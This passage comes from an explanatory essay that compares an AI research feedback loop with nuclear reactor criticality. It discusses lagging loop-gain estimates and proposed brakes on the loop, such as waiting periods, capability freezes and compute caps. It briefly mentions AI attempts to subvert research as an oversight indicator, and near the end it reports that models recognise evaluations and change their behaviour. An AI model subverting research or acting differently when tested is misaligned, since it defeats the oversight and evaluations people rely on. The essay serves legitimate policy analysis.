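The formula only holds once the pace has settled, however. The count in a pile usually settles within minutes, and Fermi's group could leave the pile alone until it did. The pace of AI research can take years to settle, and the loop gain keeps changing in the meantime. Suppose that outside inputs alone would double algorithmic efficiency once a year, that hardening is 0.6, and that the loop gain rises by 0.2 a year:

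| Year | True loop gain | Pace compared with the start | Loop gain calculated from the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.04 times | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.15 times | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.35 times | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.7 times | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.4 times | 0.58 |

The laboratory reaches the threshold in year five, when its plot shows a loop gain of only 0.58. A straight line through the plot's last two points predicts the crossing in the middle of year eight. If the loop gain keeps rising at the same rate, the equation gives infinite growth a couple of months before that. The error is dangerous because the predicted crossing is too late. Someone who knew the hardening and the growth of outside inputs could correct for the lag, but nobody has measured either well.

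### Why the crossing could pass unnoticed

Other signs of the crossing would also be faint. In Burtsev's model, the growth rate of a small lead passes smoothly through zero at the threshold, so Burtsev concludes that a newly supercritical system may be hard to distinguish from one that is merely speeding up. Suppose a laboratory's research costs fall threefold a year, with a hardening of 0.6 and a six-month delay. Over a year, a lead of 1% would grow to about 1.025% if the laboratory's reproduction number were 1.05 and shrink to about 0.975% if it were 0.95, a difference that no existing benchmark could detect.

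Crossing the threshold by this small a margin isn't an emergency, because at a reproduction number of 1.05 the lead takes 28 years to double. It becomes dangerous if the reproduction number keeps rising, and by then the laboratory may have been above the threshold for a year or more without knowing it.

Forethought also argues that even perfect measurements of the present cannot confirm or rule out growth to infinity, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at every later level. Faster growth in one range can make up for slower growth in another. Suppose the growth rate of efficiency always equals the natural logarithm of efficiency. Efficiency then grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. If the growth rate instead equals that logarithm raised to the power 1.01, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. Yet at any efficiency from e to e¹⁰, an 8,000-fold range,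 the two growth rates differ by at most 2.4%.

Forethought gives the example of an AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Standard economic models would suggest hyperbolic growth, but if that pattern continued, the AI's ability would always be finite. Forethought therefore treats an elasticity above one as limited evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below one as limited evidence against it. This uncertainty matters less for practical decisions, because a company deciding whether to train its next model needs to know about the next few rounds of improvement, and the loop gain is relevant to those.

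### What laboratories could report

According to Cunningham and colleagues, "arguably the most important empirical exercise" on the subject is to estimate the loop gain, track it and extrapolate when it might cross one. This would require accurate estimates. If two estimates a year apart were 0.4 and 0.6, a straight line through them would reach one after two more years. If each estimate could be off by 0.1, the line might reach one in as little as nine months, or never.

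Better estimates require data that the companies keep private. Besides the spending figures and experiments described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues ask for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior. They want each company to publish its total research spending with its own price index, because computing gets cheaper every year while wages don't. They also ask for the amount of computing used to refine models after pretraining, and for estimates of efficiency at several model sizes.

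Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They did not design them to measure the loop gain, but several would help:

| Indicator | What it could help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
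| How computing is divided among research activities, and its share of research spending | Growth of research effort |
| Trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks | How much AI adds to research effort |
| Share of AI-produced code and analyses with defects, by amount of human review | How much of AI's work survives into the next system |
| Number and severity of AI attempts to subvert real research | Whether people still control the process |

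Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give them to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such indicators lag behind events and come with no clear level at which to act. The loop gain does have a natural level, which is one, but a company that waited for its estimate to reach that level would act too late if the estimate lagged as badly as the one in the table above, so somebody would still have to choose a lower figure.

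Forethought suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage when models learn from tasks with checkable answers. It prefers this measure to the doubling time, which can shrink towards zero just because each round brings a bigger gain. If the generation time stopped falling, that would rule out growth to infinity, while a rapid fall would be a sign that people had less time to react.

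### What holds a reactor steady

Besides measurements, reactor operators can rely on delayed neutrons, which give them time to respond, and control rods, which let them lower k whenever they choose. Most power reactors are also designed so that k falls as they heat up. Hot uranium-238 captures more neutrons, and hot water expands, so it slows fewer neutrons down.

Suppose k is 1.001 and each ten degrees of heating lowers it by 0.0002. After the fuel has warmed by 50 degrees, k is back at one, and the power levels off without anyone moving a control rod. If heating raised k by the same amount instead, power would rise faster and faster, and the reactor would go prompt critical once the fuel had warmed by about 275 degrees.

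The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 had feedback of this second kind. Graphite slowed its neutrons, and its cooling water mainly absorbed them. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so k rose and more water boiled. During a test at low power, the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reaction going. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods' graphite sections pushed water out of the bottom of the core and at first raised k further. The power surged and destroyed the reactor within seconds.

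AI research has both negative feedback, which is the safe kind, and positive feedback. Each improvement leaves harder problems behind, and this hardening lowers the loop gain. But better AI may also help more of each improvement get through testing and deployment, which raises the gain. In Burtsev's briefly supercritical scenario, feedback is positive at first, as it was at Chernobyl, and the reproduction number rises from 0.75 to 1.06. The feedback later turns negative, and the number is back to about 0.75 by the time AI reaches human level.

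A safety measure can also increase what it is meant to reduce, as the graphite in Chernobyl's control rods increased reactivity. Chan and colleagues hope that AI tools will help people oversee AI research. But if those tools also cleared the backlog of work waiting for review, more of AI's improvements would reach the next system and the loop gain would rise.

### Long training runs and compulsory waits

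Long training runs resemble delayed neutrons, because part of the benefit of an improvement arrives only with the next model. In a reactor, delayed neutrons control how fast the reaction grows only until k exceeds one by about 0.65%. The margin in AI could be far wider. If half of further improvements had to wait for a new model, the loop gain would have to reach two before the other half could sustain acceleration on their own. However, AI can shorten training runs down to some minimum length, while nobody can speed up the radioactive decay that delays neutrons.

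A legal minimum could take effect sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes the main proposal, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

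In Burtsev's equations, such a wait can't move the threshold, because a small lead stays the same size at a reproduction number of exactly one, however long each round takes. Above the threshold, the wait only slows the lead's growth. The table shows the earlier example with a three-month wait added. That example had a reproduction number of 1.5, a hardening of 0.6 and a six-month delay.

| Yearly fall in the cost of research tasks | Time for a lead to double, six-month delay | Time for a lead to double, nine-month delay |
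|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 37 months | 43 months |
| 100-fold | 17 months | 22 months |
| No limit | Approaches 10 months | Approaches 15 months |

The wait lengthens the doubling time by about a sixth in the slowest case and by half in the fastest, so it slows research most when research is moving fastest.

More detailed forecasting models also predict modest delays. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests a 60-day wait in a recent model by Lifland's group, where it delays superintelligence by about four months. The delay is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic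 has committed to a 14-day wait, which delays superintelligence by 37 days in the same forecasting model.

These estimates may be generous, because Lifland assumes the rule covers every small improvement to a model, while the proposal covers only significantly more capable models. A company might make many small updates that never trigger the wait, or improve the software around an old model. If such quick steps could sustain an acceleration on their own, AI research would be like a prompt critical reactor, and the wait would no longer hold it back.

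In a reactor, control rods lower k and delayed neutrons limit the speed. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted by Gould and Bostock), but it is closer to extra delayed neutrons. The nearest equivalent to a control rod is a freeze, which *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines as a ban on using any model above a chosen level of capability for AI research. Once a laboratory has reached that level, smarter models can't speed up its research, so most of the feedback stops. Only cheaper ways to run the permitted models would still add to the feedback.

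A third brake is to limit computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and then shift most of it away from research on making AI more capable. The paper roughly estimates that capping such research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Where people and AI share the research, a cap might lower the loop gain as well as slow progress. The comparison by elifland and romeo favours combining a cap, which works at once, with a lag or freeze, which has more effect later.

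### Fermi's understanding

Chicago Pile-1 had few of the usual safeguards, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that understanding kept it safe. In the account on If Anyone Builds It, young men waiting to be drafted stacked the bricks, and the pile stood in the middle of a large city without a containment building. A senior official, James Conant, is said to have turned white when he found out. But Fermi knew why the bricks grew more radioactive together, and he announced beforehand which pull of the rod would make the radiation count climb without levelling off. He also knew how much further he would have to go to reach prompt criticality, and he stopped well short of it.

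They argue that without someone like Fermi, inspectors and safety handbooks would have made little difference, because nobody would have known what to inspect. They think AI developers are in that position, "very, very far" from a theory comparable to his. They also argue that expert disagreement about where the danger starts is no reason to relax, because if the experts can't calculate the threshold, developers can't know how close they are to it.

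They concede that a good theory can still miss something. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test released about three times the expected energy, because its designers had treated one form of lithium as inert. Fermi ran his pile at very low power, so he did not encounter effects that appear only in more powerful reactors. One of these surprised his colleagues in 1944, when the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut itself down within hours of starting. Fission was producing xenon, a strong neutron absorber, faster than anyone had allowed for. The engineers had built in room for extra fuel, and adding it solved the problem.

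The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that understanding can come from slow, careful work below the threshold. Fermi's group measured smaller piles first, then predicted the critical layer from the pile's own neutron counts rather than from theory alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly argues for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. A slower loop would give researchers more time to study each model before it helped to build the next, and the proposed measurements would show whether the loop gain was rising.

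This reply is sound for the loop gain, because a laboratory can estimate that gain without understanding how its models think. It is weaker for the other dangers that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. A neutron behaves the same way in a small pile as in a large one, but a more capable AI may behave in ways that earlier models gave no reason to expect, including during tests. Chan and colleagues point out that leading models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour in response.

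The reply also depends on how much time a slower loop would provide. Amodei writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock answer that a 60-day wait would give only about four months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States would probably need an agreement with China to get that much time.
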